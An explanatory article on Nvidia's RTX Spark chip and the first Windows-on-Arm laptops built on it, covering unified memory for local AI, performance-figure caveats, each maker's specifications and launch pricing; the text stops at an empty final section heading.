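# The first RTX Spark laptops from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI

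## What is RTX Spark, and what went on sale on October 16, 2026?

RTX Spark is a chip for Windows computers from Nvidia, the American company best known for its graphics processors. It combines an Arm main processor, from the same family as the processors in phones, with a graphics processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Most laptop makers buy these two parts separately. The two processors share up to 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The first laptops with the chip went on sale on October 16, 2026, from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI, at prices from $2,599. Nvidia markets them to people who edit video, write software or play games, and especially emphasizes their ability to run AI models without a data center.

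### An Arm processor and a graphics processor on one memory

A computer's main processor, or CPU, has a small number of powerful cores that work through a program's instructions more or less in order. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. This suits both drawing pictures and running AI models, because running a model mostly involves multiplying very large tables of numbers.

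The full version of RTX Spark, which Nvidia (2026) announced in June, has 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores. Nvidia calls the CPU "Grace" and designed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that mostly makes phone chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) describes the chip as two pieces of silicon in one package. One is Nvidia's GPU, and the other is a MediaTek design that holds the CPU and the chip's external connections. A link that carries 600GB per second joins them. Ten of the CPU cores are fast (Arm's Cortex-X925), and the other ten are smaller cores that handle light work on less power (the Cortex-A725).

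The memory is the part that matters most for AI. In an ordinary gaming laptop, the CPU has its own memory, perhaps 32GB, and the graphics card has a separate and much smaller one, perhaps 8GB. If the owner runs an AI model that takes up 20GB, only 8GB of it fits in the graphics card's memory. The rest has to stay in the CPU's memory, and the model runs very slowly because either the CPU does that share of the arithmetic or the data crosses a comparatively narrow connection every time the GPU needs it. On an RTX Spark laptop with 32GB of unified memory, the GPU can read all 20GB directly.

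Unified memory also has drawbacks. Windows, the browser and the model all share the same 32GB, so the GPU never gets all of it. The memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in thin laptops, which is slower than the memory on a good graphics card. A model small enough to fit on a gaming laptop's graphics card may therefore well run faster there, though an RTX Spark laptop can hold larger models.

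Apple has sold laptops with unified memory for years. The Decoder's *Nvidia pitches RTX Spark* points out that Apple's M4 Max chip also supports up to 128GB, with a memory bandwidth of 546GB per second. But Apple cannot offer CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that much AI and creative software depends on. CUDA runs natively on RTX Spark, which The Decoder considers Nvidia's real advantage.

### Two versions with the same name

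Nvidia sells the chip in two versions, both called N1X. One has 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores, as announced in June. The other has 18 CPU cores and 5,120 GPU cores. A shopper who sees "RTX Spark N1X" on a label has to check the core counts to know which version is inside.

The smaller version also supports less memory, though Nvidia has raised the limit. In early September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* gave its range as 24 to 32GB. Nvidia's product page now lists up to 64GB, compared with 128GB for the larger chip.

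Both versions are rated at 45 to 80 watts on that page. A chip that gets 80 watts can run at higher speeds for longer than an identical chip that gets 45. How much power a laptop maker allows depends on the cooling, which depends on how thin and quiet the machine is meant to be. Two laptops with the same N1X could therefore differ noticeably in speed, and a well-cooled 18-core machine might beat a poorly cooled 20-core one at some long jobs.

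The power rating also matters when comparing the chip with the GeForce RTX 5070, one of Nvidia's separate graphics cards for desktops, as people have done since June. HotHardware observed that both have 6,144 cores. The count is correct, but a desktop card can draw far more power than a laptop chip that must also power a CPU. Nvidia made a more modest comparison, saying that graphics performance can come close to the *laptop* version of the RTX 5070, depending on the application, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Officially Enters the Windows PC CPU Market With RTX Spark*.

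### Running a model on the laptop

Most people use AI over the internet: their text goes to a company's data center, and the answer comes back. Local AI means running the model on one's own computer instead. Walker (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*, gives Nvidia's practical case for it: the code and files that the model works on stay on the PC, and the user pays no cloud fee for each token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.)

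Both benefits apply only to work that stays on the machine. Much of the software for these laptops consists of AI agents, programs in which a model carries out multistep tasks by using other programs. Some agents use cloud models as well as local ones, so some queries leave the machine. Nvidia's OpenShell, which limits what an agent may do, can disguise personal details in those queries.

Whether a model can run locally depends first of all on its size. A model consists of parameters, also called weights: the numbers that it learned in training. To run at a reasonable speed, all of them need to be in memory. In June Nvidia said that RTX Spark could run language models with 120 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, and at that size such a model needs

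120 billion × 2 bytes = 240GB,

nearly twice what the largest RTX Spark laptop has. With four bits per parameter, or half a byte, it needs

120 billion × 0.5 bytes = 60GB,

which fits in 128GB with room to spare. (Real files come out somewhat larger, and the model also needs working memory for the conversation itself.) Storing the parameters in fewer bits is called quantization. It costs some accuracy, because it rounds every parameter to one of a small number of values. Nvidia's claim about 120 billion parameters makes sense only with quantization.

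A model's size in memory doesn't by itself determine its speed, particularly if it uses a "mixture of experts" design, as many recent models do. Such a model uses only a small share of its parameters, called the active parameters, to produce each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to Nvidia's *Sparks Fly* (2026). The active parameters largely determine how fast it generates text, but all 284 billion have to be in memory. Even at four bits each, they take up 142GB, which is too much for any of these laptops.

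### What the petaflop counts

Nvidia's headline figure for RTX Spark is "1 petaflop" of AI performance, which means a million billion additions or multiplications per second. The figure is correct, but it describes the chip under nearly ideal conditions.

The operations are in FP4, a four-bit number format that can distinguish only 16 values. A GPU can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the same chip has a lower peak at eight bits and an even lower one at 16 bits. Counting FP4 operations is fair only for models quantized to FP4.

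Then there is sparsity. Nvidia's GPUs have a feature for models in which a developer has set half of the parameters to zero in a regular pattern. Multiplying by zero is pointless, so the hardware skips those steps, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. This doubles the rating. Nvidia did not mention sparsity in its June announcement, but The Decoder describes the figure of roughly 1,000 trillion operations as "FP4 with sparsity". There is also good indirect evidence from Nvidia itself. The company sells a small AI workstation, the DGX Spark, whose GB10 chip is a close relative of RTX Spark with the same mix of CPU cores. On its support page for that machine, Nvidia attaches a footnote to the FP4 figure: "Theoretical FP4 TOPS using the sparsity feature." (TOPS are trillions of operations per second.)

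Few of the models that people download have the required pattern of zeros. For the rest, the theoretical peak is about half a petaflop.

The 1-petaflop figure is also a peak for the larger chip. Nvidia gave it in June alongside the 6,144-core GPU, and its product page now lists "up to 1 petaflop" for all of RTX Spark, with no separate number for the 5,120-core version. At the same clock speed, the smaller chip would reach five-sixths of that figure, or about 0.83 petaflop with sparsity and 0.42 without. Power limits may lower both numbers in practice. Nvidia rates the desktop version of the 20-core chip at 140 watts, and a laptop running at 45 to 80 watts probably couldn't sustain the same speed through a long job.

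Comparisons with other companies' chips need similar care. The Decoder compares RTX Spark's 1,000 TOPS with 38 TOPS for the Neural Engine in Apple's M4 Max, but rightly warns that the conditions are very different, since Apple's figure is for eight-bit whole numbers. The comparison also leaves out the M4 Max's GPU, where Mac users generally run large language models.

Even an honest count of operations would be a poor guide to how quickly a chatbot answers. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, so the petaflop figure matters at this stage. But it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read all of the active parameters from memory for each token. Memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read each second, then usually limits the speed, and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

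### Windows on an Arm processor

For decades, developers wrote Windows programs for Intel and AMD processors, which use an instruction set called x86. RTX Spark's Arm CPU cannot execute x86 instructions directly. An Nvidia chip also powered Microsoft's original Surface RT, an Arm tablet from 2012 that could not run ordinary Windows programs at all.

The current version of Windows on Arm handles this much better. It includes Prism, software that translates x86 programs as they run. Translation takes some processing, so programs that developers have rebuilt for Arm should run faster and use less power. How much a translated program slows down depends on what it does. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia's game-changing RTX Spark laptops are coming in October* (2026), an Nvidia spokesperson said the slowdown is negligible in games limited by the GPU, but conceded that games that rely heavily on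 the CPU, such as real-time strategy games, could slow down more.

Some software doesn't run at all. Prism cannot translate kernel-mode drivers, programs that run inside the core of the operating system, and HotHardware says games with strict anti-cheat systems are a particular problem. Such software needs a new Arm version from its developer.

Nvidia has worked with software companies, most prominently Adobe, to prepare native versions of their programs, but not all of them were ready in time. Gibson (2026) reported in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops* that Photoshop and Premiere had native support through beta releases at launch, with Adobe's Substance 3D tools to follow.

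### From the unveiling to the first sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unveiled RTX Spark at the Computex trade show in Taipei on June 1, 2026. Nvidia promised laptops and small desktops "this fall" but gave no prices. On September 3, around the time of the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, Nvidia narrowed the date to October and confirmed the two N1X versions. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* said the exact timing would depend on the manufacturer.

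Preorders opened on October 7. *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) gave Friday, October 16, as the first shipping date, and Nvidia announced that day that the laptops were available. Nvidia described a rollout, so sales began on October 16, but not every model was necessarily in every shop. By October 28, all six makers had laptops available, according to *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) on Nvidia's blog. The first compact desktops followed on November 18.

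The lineup changed slightly after June. That month, *Every confirmed NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops announced at Computex 2026* (Manila Bulletin, 2026) listed HP's machine as the OmniBook X 14. By the time of the preorders, *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) listed the OmniBook Ultra 16 instead. Lenovo added a second model, the Yoga 9n 2-in-1, at IFA.

The table lists one main launch model for each maker. Four of the model names include the screen size, rounded to the inch. For the other two, the table gives the range of screen sizes that Nvidia announced for all RTX Spark laptops.

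| Maker | Model | Screen size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASUS | ProArt P16 | 16-inch class |
| Dell | XPS 16 Creator Edition | 16-inch class |
| HP | OmniBook Ultra 16 | 16-inch class |
| Lenovo | Yoga Pro 9n | 14 to 16 inches |
| Microsoft | Surface Laptop Ultra | 14 to 16 inches |
| MSI | Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 16-inch class |

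## What hardware did each maker offer?

All six makers bought the same N1X chip from Nvidia, so their laptops differ mainly in memory, drive, screen, ports and case. Memory needs the most thought before buying, because the owner can't add more later and the amount partly determines which version of the chip the laptop has.

### Memory and chip version go together

Only the larger version of the chip, with 20 CPU cores, supports more than 64GB of memory, so every 128GB laptop uses it. The 24GB base model of Microsoft's laptop uses the smaller version, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* (2026).

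A laptop with 32, 48 or 64GB could contain either version. But anyone who needs 128GB for a large language model has to take the larger graphics processor too. Someone who wants that processor for games, and would be happy with 24GB, may have to pay for memory the games never use.

The memory is also permanent. ASUS's *ProArt P16 (H7607)*, the specification sheet for the company's top model, describes it as 128GB "on board", meaning soldered to the circuit board. The sheet lists expansion slots for drives but none for memory. Soldering is normal with LPDDR5X because its fast, low-voltage signals need very short connections to the processor. LPCAMM2 is a removable module for this kind of memory, but neither ASUS nor Microsoft mentions it. The other four makers very probably solder their memory as well, since they use the same chip.

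Storage is easier to change. Most current laptops keep their files on a solid-state drive, or SSD, which plugs into a socket called an M.2 slot. If the maker leaves the slot accessible, the owner can start with a small drive and buy a bigger one when prices fall. People who experiment with local AI may need a bigger one because they tend to collect models. A model with 120 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 60GB on the drive as well as in memory, so eight of them would nearly fill a 512GB drive even without Windows.

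### ASUS: ProArt P16 and ProArt P14

ASUS gives full specifications for one version of the ProArt P16, which has the 20-core chip, 128GB of memory and a 2TB drive. Cheaper versions have less memory and storage. *Asus ProArt P16 launching with 1,600 nit Tandem OLED display* (Alderson, 2026) lists memory sizes of 24, 32, 48, 64 and 128GB, and drives of 512GB, 1TB and 2TB. ASUS's product page, *ProArt P16 (H7607, RTX Spark)*, advertises "up to" 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores, so some versions presumably have the smaller chip. The page doesn't give the smallest memory size available with the larger chip.

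The P16 has two M.2 slots, one of which holds the original drive, so an owner can add a second drive without removing the first. Both slots take the common 2280 size (22mm wide and 80mm long) and support PCIe 5.0, which is newer and faster than the PCIe 4.0 that ASUS's own drives use. Over four lanes, the usual number for an SSD, PCIe 4.0 can carry about 8GB per second and PCIe 5.0 about 16GB. At those theoretical limits, a 60GB model would load into memory in 7.5 seconds over PCIe 4.0 and just under four over PCIe 5.0, though real drives are slower. People usually load a model once and then use it for a while, so saving a few seconds is a weak reason to replace a drive that works.

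ASUS warns that only single-sided SSDs fit as upgrades, because other components sit close to the slot. This rules out some high-capacity drives that have memory chips on both sides, which someone who stores many large models might want.

The top version has a 16-inch OLED touchscreen that has 3,840 × 2,400 pixels, refreshes up to 120 times a second (120Hz) and works with a stylus. Each pixel in an OLED screen makes its own light and can switch off completely, which gives very deep blacks. ASUS uses a "tandem" OLED, which stacks two light-emitting layers for more brightness. The company rates it at 700 nits (a unit of brightness), with a peak of 1,600 nits for HDR video, which has a wider range between dark and bright than ordinary video. Many ordinary laptop screens reach 300 to 500 nits. ASUS also puts "up to" before the 4K tandem OLED on its product page, so cheaper versions of the P16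 may have a different screen.

ASUS includes three USB-C ports, each of which carries data at up to 40 gigabits per second and can also connect a display or a charger. It adds a USB-A port, HDMI 2.1, a headphone jack and a reader for full-size SD cards, including the fast SD Express type. A photographer or video editor could probably manage without an adapter.

The laptop measures 35.4 by 24.3cm and weighs 1.77kg. ASUS advertises it as 12.9mm thick, but the specification sheet gives a range of 12.9 to 15.9mm.

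The smaller ProArt P14 weighs 1.48kg, 290 grams less than the P16, according to Stout in *ASUS ProArt P16, P14 RTX Spark*. It has the same style of machined metal body, in black or white, and its OLED screen also runs at 120Hz, with a peak brightness of up to 1,600 nits. The resolution goes up to "3K", a loose marketing term for a screen roughly 3,000 pixels wide. Stout lists the P14 as 13.9mm thick and the P16 as 12.9mm. The P16 figure is for its thinnest point, and the P14 figure may be too.

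The P14's memory sizes are less clear. Stout lists 24, 32, 36, 48, 64 and 128GB for the P14 and P16 together. Alderson's list for the P16 omits 36GB, so that size may belong to the P14 or may be a mistake. The combined list also doesn't show whether ASUS sells the P14 with 128GB, so anyone hoping to run the largest models on the smallest machine would need to check with the shop before ordering.

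### Microsoft: Surface Laptop Ultra

Microsoft sells a single size, with a 15-inch screen and 24, 32, 48, 64 or 128GB of memory. Its product page, *Surface Laptop Ultra*, also shows that the 24GB model comes with Windows 11 Home and the others with Windows 11 Pro, which adds management and security features for businesses.

In the page's footnote on battery life, Microsoft describes the test machine as having 64GB of memory and the 6,144-core GPU. This was a preproduction laptop, and the footnote doesn't rule out a 64GB model with the smaller chip, but it is good evidence that the larger chip is available with 64GB. The summary below combines this with TechSpot's report on the base model and Nvidia's limit for the smaller chip.

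| Memory | Chip version | Windows 11 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24GB | 18 CPU cores, 5,120 GPU cores | Home |
| 32GB | Unknown | Pro |
| 48GB | Unknown | Pro |
| 64GB | 20 CPU cores, 6,144 GPU cores (in Microsoft's test machine) | Pro |
| 128GB | 20 CPU cores, 6,144 GPU cores | Pro |

Buyers can choose a 512GB, 1TB or 2TB drive. TechSpot reports that all of them are removable, and that the 512GB drive uses PCIe 4.0 while the two larger ones use PCIe 5.0. Microsoft promises published repair guides, replacement parts and "internal wayfinding", which presumably means markings inside the case that help people find the right screws and parts. It describes the drive, but not the memory, as upgradeable.

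The screen is a mini-LED touchscreen. Unlike an OLED, it is a liquid-crystal display lit by many tiny lamps behind it. The laptop can dim the lamps behind the dark parts of a picture and brighten the others. Such a screen can get very bright, but each lamp lights many pixels, so a white object on a black background may have a faint halo. Microsoft rates the screen's peak HDR brightness at 2,000 nits, compared with 1,600 for ASUS's OLED. The 2,000-nit figure applies when the bright area covers a tenth of the screen, and Microsoft notes that sustained brightness is lower.

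Reports disagree about the resolution, and the two most common answers both appear to be wrong. Microsoft gives a density of 262 pixels per inch on a screen that measures 15 inches diagonally, so the diagonal must be about

262 × 15 = 3,930 pixels long.

LaptopMedia's *Surface Laptop Ultra*, published before the launch, describes the screen as having a 3:2 shape and 2,880 × 1,920 pixels. A screen with those dimensions has a diagonal of

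√(2,880² + 1,920²) ≈ 3,461 pixels,

which over 15 inches comes to only 231 pixels per inch. TechSpot calls the screen 4K, a term that usually means 3,840 pixels across. In a 3:2 shape that would give about 308 pixels per inch, which is too many. The resolution that fits Microsoft's own density is about 3,270 × 2,180. The exact figure may differ by a few pixels, since the 15 inches and the 262 are probably both rounded.

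Like ASUS's screen, the Surface's runs at up to 120Hz. It supports touch, but Microsoft says it doesn't support the Surface Pen, the Slim Pen or similar accessories. Illustrators who know the Surface name from Microsoft's pen-friendly tablets could easily miss this.

The Surface has the same mix of ports as the ProArt P16: three USB-C, one USB-A, HDMI, an SD card reader and a headphone jack. One of the USB-C ports holds the charging cable with magnets, so the cable should come away if somebody trips over it instead of pulling the laptop off the table. Earlier Surface laptops also had a magnetic charging connector, but it was Microsoft's own design rather than standard USB-C. The new port charges at up to 140 watts. According to TechSpot, the other two USB-C ports and the HDMI port can together drive up to three 4K displays at 60Hz.

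Only upper limits are available for the laptop's size and weight. LaptopMedia put it at under 18mm thick and under 4.5 pounds (2.04kg), so it may or may not be heavier than the ProArt P16.

### Lenovo: Yoga Pro 9n and Yoga 9n 2-in-1

Lenovo's main model, the Yoga Pro 9n, is a conventional laptop with up to 128GB of memory. Thurrott's *IFA 2026* (2026) lists up to 4TB of storage across two M.2 slots, twice the maximum that ASUS or Microsoft installs. Thurrott also identifies the memory as LPDDR5X-9400. The number is its speed, 9,400 million transfers per second on each data line.

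The chip has up to 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores, according to TechFinitive's *First look at Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n* (2026), a hands-on report from the Berlin show. As with ASUS, "up to" suggests that Lenovo also offers the smaller version. The memory sizes between the smallest and largest are unconfirmed, as is which chip comes with each size.

The Yoga has a 15.3-inch OLED screen with 2,560 × 1,600 pixels, or about 197 pixels per inch, compared with 283 on the ProArt P16's best screen and 262 on the Surface. Text and fine detail will look a little less crisp from close up. The screen refreshes at 165Hz, the highest confirmed rate among these laptops, which makes fast movement smoother. This is more useful for playing games than for retouching photographs or reading a chatbot's answers.

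The Yoga Pro 9n's most unusual feature is its touchpad, which doubles as a drawing surface. TweakTown's *Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n with NVIDIA RTX Spark and haptic trackpad*, based on pictures from before the launch, says the laptop includes a pen that attaches magnetically to the lid. The user draws on the pad and watches the result on the screen, as with a separate graphics tablet. The same pictures show HDMI, a USB-A port, a USB-C port and a headphone jack on the left side. There are more connections on the right, but the full set of ports, the weight and the thickness are unconfirmed. TechFinitive found the all-aluminium case very solid and said the laptop "isn't the slimmest around".

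Shoppers may want to check for the "n" in Yoga Pro 9n, because Lenovo also makes a Yoga Pro 9i, which has the same kind of touchpad but an Intel processor.

Lenovo's second RTX Spark laptop is a convertible whose screen folds back for use as a large tablet. Thurrott and TechFinitive call it the Yoga Pro 9n 2-in-1, while Notebookcheck calls it the Yoga 9 2-in-1. Thurrott lists up to 128GB of memory and two drive slots for both Lenovo laptops, but TechFinitive and Notebookcheck say the convertible holds less than the other model, with at most 64GB and a single drive of up to 2TB. They are probably right, because their accounts are more specific and agree with each other.

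The convertible's one drive slot also takes a shorter, 42mm drive, and shops sell fewer of these than 80mm drives. Notebookcheck reports that Lenovo fits a QLC drive. QLC drives store four bits in each memory cell, which makes them cheap for their capacity but slower at writing large amounts of data at once, such as a folder of downloaded models. Reading the models back is much less of a problem.

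Its 16-inch OLED screen is slightly larger than the Yoga Pro 9n's and has 2,880 × 1,800 pixels. The ports include two USB-C sockets that carry video, power and data at 40 gigabits per second. The convertible weighs 1.94kg, 170 grams more than ASUS's 16-inch laptop, and TechFinitive links the weight to the laptop's large battery. That is fine for a laptop in a bag, but a typical tablet weighs about half a kilogram, and few people will want to hold nearly four times that in one hand for long. The folding screen is probably more useful for drawing at a desk or showing something to a person across the table.

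### HP: OmniBook Ultra 16 and OmniBook X 14

HP also has two sizes, the OmniBook Ultra 16 and the 14-inch OmniBook X. Shida reports in *Nvidia RTX Spark für 2.999,99 US-Dollar* that HP showed both at IFA and offers each with either version of the chip. HP is the only maker whose smaller laptop has been explicitly reported to be available with the full 20-core chip. Both laptops appeared briefly in HP's American online shop before the launch, and the cheapest OmniBook X 14 there had the 18-core version.

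According to Killian's *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review* (2026), the Ultra 16 starts at 32GB of memory, so HP's large model has no 24GB version like those from ASUS and Microsoft. The higher minimum arguably helps buyers who want to run AI locally, since they can't add memory later. The maximum is probably 128GB. An earlier Notebookcheck headline that Shida links to lists 128GB of memory and a 3K OLED screen for HP's new RTX Spark laptops, but the headline alone doesn't establish whether both sizes have both features.

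Killian tested the larger laptop and confirms that it has an HDR OLED screen and an all-aluminium body. Killian praises the screen and build quality and calls the chassis lightweight, without giving a figure. The exact weight, thickness, refresh rate, ports and drive sizes are unconfirmed for both OmniBooks, as is whether an owner can replace the drives.

### Dell and MSI

Dell said in its preview that the XPS 16 Creator Edition comes with up to 128GB of unified memory. The 128GB version must have the 20-core chip. The other memory sizes, drives, screen resolution and type, ports and weight are unconfirmed, as is whether Dell also uses the smaller chip.

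Dell's XPS 16 Creator Edition is a different laptop from the XPS 16 it sells with an Intel processor, but some reports on the RTX Spark launch call the new machine just "XPS 16". A weight or a list of ports under the short name may therefore belong to the Intel laptop. The two could share much of their design, but it would be rash to copy figures from one to the other.

MSI's Prestige N16 Flip AI+ is the only one of the six main launch models that folds. MSI uses the word "Flip" for laptops with a 360-degree hinge. The user can fold the screen back against the underside to make a thick tablet, or stop partway and stand the machine up like a tent. Its closest rival is Lenovo's convertible, which is also in the 16-inch class.

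The Lenovo and MSI convertibles are hard to compare because MSI's memory sizes, chip versions, storage, screen type, ports and weight are unconfirmed. Lenovo's stops at 64GB of memory, so an MSI with 128GB would be the obvious choice for someone who wants both a folding screen and the largest AI models. Weight also matters more in a convertible, since people are meant to pick it up and turn it around. Anyone interested in the MSI would do well to check at least its memory and weight on the company's specification page before ordering.

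### The laptops side by side

The table identifies the chip version by its number of CPU cores. "Unknown" means the figure is unconfirmed, though the maker may well list it in its own shop.

| Laptop | CPU cores | Memory | Storage | Screen | Weight and thickness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | Up to 20 | 24, 32, 48, 64 or 128GB | 512GB, 1TB or 2TB; two M.2 slots | 16-inch OLED, up to 3,840 × 2,400, 120Hz | 1.77kg; 12.9 to 15.9mm |
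| ASUS ProArt P14 | Unknown | Unknown (24 to 128GB across the P14 and P16) | Unknown | 14-inch OLED, up to 3K, 120Hz | 1.48kg; 13.9mm |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | 20 with 128GB; otherwise unknown | Up to 128GB | Unknown | 16-inch class; type unknown | Unknown |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | 18 or 20 | From 32GB, probably to 128GB | Unknown | 16-inch OLED, probably 3K | Unknown |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | 18 or 20 | Unknown | Unknown | 14-inch; type unknown | Unknown |
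| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | Up to 20 | Up to 128GB | Up to 4TB; two M.2 slots | 15.3-inch OLED, 2,560 × 1,600, 165Hz | Unknown |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | Up to 20 | Up to 64GB | Up to 2TB; one M.2 slot | 16-inch folding OLED, 2,880 × 1,800 | 1.94kg; thickness unknown |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 18 or 20 | 24, 32, 48, 64 or 128GB | 512GB, 1TB or 2TB; removable | 15-inch mini-LED touchscreen, about 3,270 × 2,180, 120Hz | Under 2.04kg; under 18mm |
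| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 16-inch class, folding; type unknown | Unknown |

Memory matters most for local AI. ASUS and Microsoft start at 24GB, and HP's Ultra 16 starts at 32GB. Lenovo's convertible stops at 64GB, while several of the others reach 128GB. Microsoft uses a mini-LED screen, while ASUS, Lenovo and HP's larger model use OLED. ASUS's ProArt P14 has the lowest confirmed weight, at 1.48kg. Among the laptops confirmed to offer 128GB, the ProArt P16 has the lowest exact published weight, at 1.77kg.

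## What did the laptops cost, and what did extra memory add?

The cheapest RTX Spark laptops cost $2,599.99 in the United States at launch. The highest confirmed price is $5,899.99, for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra with 128GB of memory and a 1TB drive. Microsoft charges $2,200 to go from 32GB to 128GB of memory, or about $23 per added gigabyte, which accounts for two-thirds of that gap.

### Starting prices

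On October 7, the day preorders opened, TechSpot listed starting prices for all six main launch models, from about $2,600 for Microsoft's to $3,800 for Dell's. The headline of Hunt's *I rounded up all the RTX Spark laptops you can preorder* (2026) gives the Dell's price as $3,799. ASUS and HP also sell smaller, less expensive models. ASUS's ProArt P14 costs the same as the cheapest Surface, according to GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99*. Shida reported that HP's US online store listed the OmniBook X 14 at $2,999.99 shortly before the launch.

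| Laptop | US starting price | Memory at that price | CPU cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | $2,599.99 | 24GB | 18 |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | $2,599.99 | Probably 24GB | 18 |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | $2,999.99 (before launch) | Unknown | 18 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | About $3,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | $3,200 | Probably 32GB | Unknown |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | $3,300 | Unknown | Unknown |
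| ASUS ProArt P16 | $3,400 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | $3,799 | Unknown | Unknown |

These prices are not directly comparable because the configurations differ. Microsoft has the lowest price among the six main models partly because its cheapest version has the smaller chip, the least memory and the smallest drive (512GB). A Surface with the 20-core chip costs at least $3,699.99, according to Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live*. That is more than the starting price of every other laptop in the table except Dell's.

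Some of those other laptops may well have the larger chip at their starting price. In *Preisübersicht*, a comparison of German prices, Timm found that most makers launched mainly with the 20-core version. If MSI's $3,300 laptop has the 20-core chip, it costs $400 less than the equivalent Surface and adds a folding screen. If it has the 18-core chip, it costs $700 more than a Surface with the same chip.

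Stout gave a single starting price of $2,599 for the ASUS ProArt P16 and P14, while TechSpot listed the P16 at $3,400. The lower price almost certainly applies only to the P14, because Stout attributed it to the retailer Best Buy, where GamesRadar+ found the P14 at that price.

These prices were higher than people had expected. Shida recalled earlier forecasts of $1,799 for laptops with the smaller chip and around $2,899 for those with the larger one. Microsoft's prices were about $800 higher for both.

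For someone who mainly plays games, $2,599.99 is hard to justify. GamesRadar+ noted that this is about the average price of a gaming laptop with Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti. That separate graphics chip is one step above the RTX 5070, which Nvidia compares to RTX Spark. The RTX Spark laptops are thinner, but few games need all their memory.

### What Microsoft charges for memory

Microsoft's laptop has the most detailed confirmed prices, so it is the best one for working out what extra memory costs. Windows Central lists three US configurations, and Microsoft gives the Windows editions.

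| Memory | CPU cores | Drive | Windows 11 edition | US price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24GB | 18 | 512GB | Home | $2,599.99 |
| 32GB | 20 | 1TB | Pro | $3,699.99 |
| 128GB | 20 | 1TB | Pro | $5,899.99 |

The second and third differ only in memory, which makes the calculation simple:

$5,899.99 − $3,699.99 = $2,200 for 96GB more,

$2,200 ÷ 96GB ≈ $22.92 per gigabyte.

The step from the first to the second costs $1,100 and adds only 8GB of memory, but it also includes the larger chip, twice the storage and Windows Pro. This makes the price of the extra memory harder to work out. If the full $1,100 were for memory, it would come to $137.50 per gigabyte.

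Microsoft's German prices help to separate the cost of memory from the cost of storage. Timm lists three versions with the same 18-core chip: €2,899 for 24GB and a 512GB drive, €3,399 for 24GB and a 1TB drive, and €3,759 for 32GB and a 1TB drive. The larger drive adds €500. The extra 8GB of memory adds €360, or €45 per gigabyte, though that includes German sales tax and the change from Windows Home to Pro.

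A rough American equivalent follows from the price of the base model, which is $2,599.99 in one country and €2,899 in the other, or about 90 cents per euro. If Microsoft divides up the price in the same way in both countries, the $1,100 breaks down as

- about $450 for the larger drive,
- about $320 for 8GB of memory and Windows Pro,
- about $330 for the larger chip.

The last figure is the least certain because it is what remains after subtracting the other two. It suggests that the chip accounts for less than a third of the price step. The buyer gets two more CPU cores and 20% more GPU cores for roughly $330.

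Some buyers might prefer not to pay for a larger drive, since they can replace the drive themselves, but Microsoft gives them little chance to avoid it. Its smallest drive with the 20-core chip is 1TB, and Timm's table shows no 18-core Surface with 32GB of memory and a 512GB drive. A buyer who needs only a little more memory than the base model has must also pay for more storage.

The German list also shows that Microsoft sells the 32GB Surface with either chip. If two Surfaces with the same memory and drive have different prices, the cheaper one may have a different processor rather than a discount.

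Memory may not cost the same per gigabyte at every step. The 8GB step in Germany costs about $40 per gigabyte on the conversion above, although Windows Pro accounts for some of that. A German retailer sells the 18-core Surface with 48GB and a 1TB drive for €4,599, which is €840 more than Microsoft charges for the 32GB version, or €52.50 per extra gigabyte. Part of that difference could be the retailer's markup, but both per-gigabyte figures are well above the $23 average for the larger step to 128GB.

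This makes it risky to guess the prices of the sizes in between. If the price rose evenly from 32GB to 128GB, a 64GB Surface with the 20-core chip and a 1TB drive would cost about $4,430, but the real price may well be higher. Microsoft's US prices for 48GB and 64GB are unconfirmed.

### 128GB from the other makers

Microsoft's $5,899.99 is the only confirmed US price for an RTX Spark laptop with 128GB of memory. Stout reports that ASUS sells a 128GB model through its own online shop, Best Buy and the electronics chain Micro Center, but does not give the price. Dell and Lenovo also offer up to 128GB, and HP probably does, but their 128GB prices are unconfirmed. Whether MSI sells a 128GB model is also unconfirmed.

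Microsoft's pricing suggests that a laptop advertised "from $3,000" and "with up to 128GB" is likely to cost more than $5,000 with 128GB. Microsoft charges $2,200 to go from 32GB to 128GB. HP's OmniBook Ultra 16 starts at $3,200, apparently with 32GB. If HP charged the same for the upgrade, the 128GB version would cost an estimated $5,400, or more if the $3,200 model has the smaller chip. On the same assumption, Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n would cost at least $5,200.

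### How the prices compare with a MacBook Pro and other Surfaces

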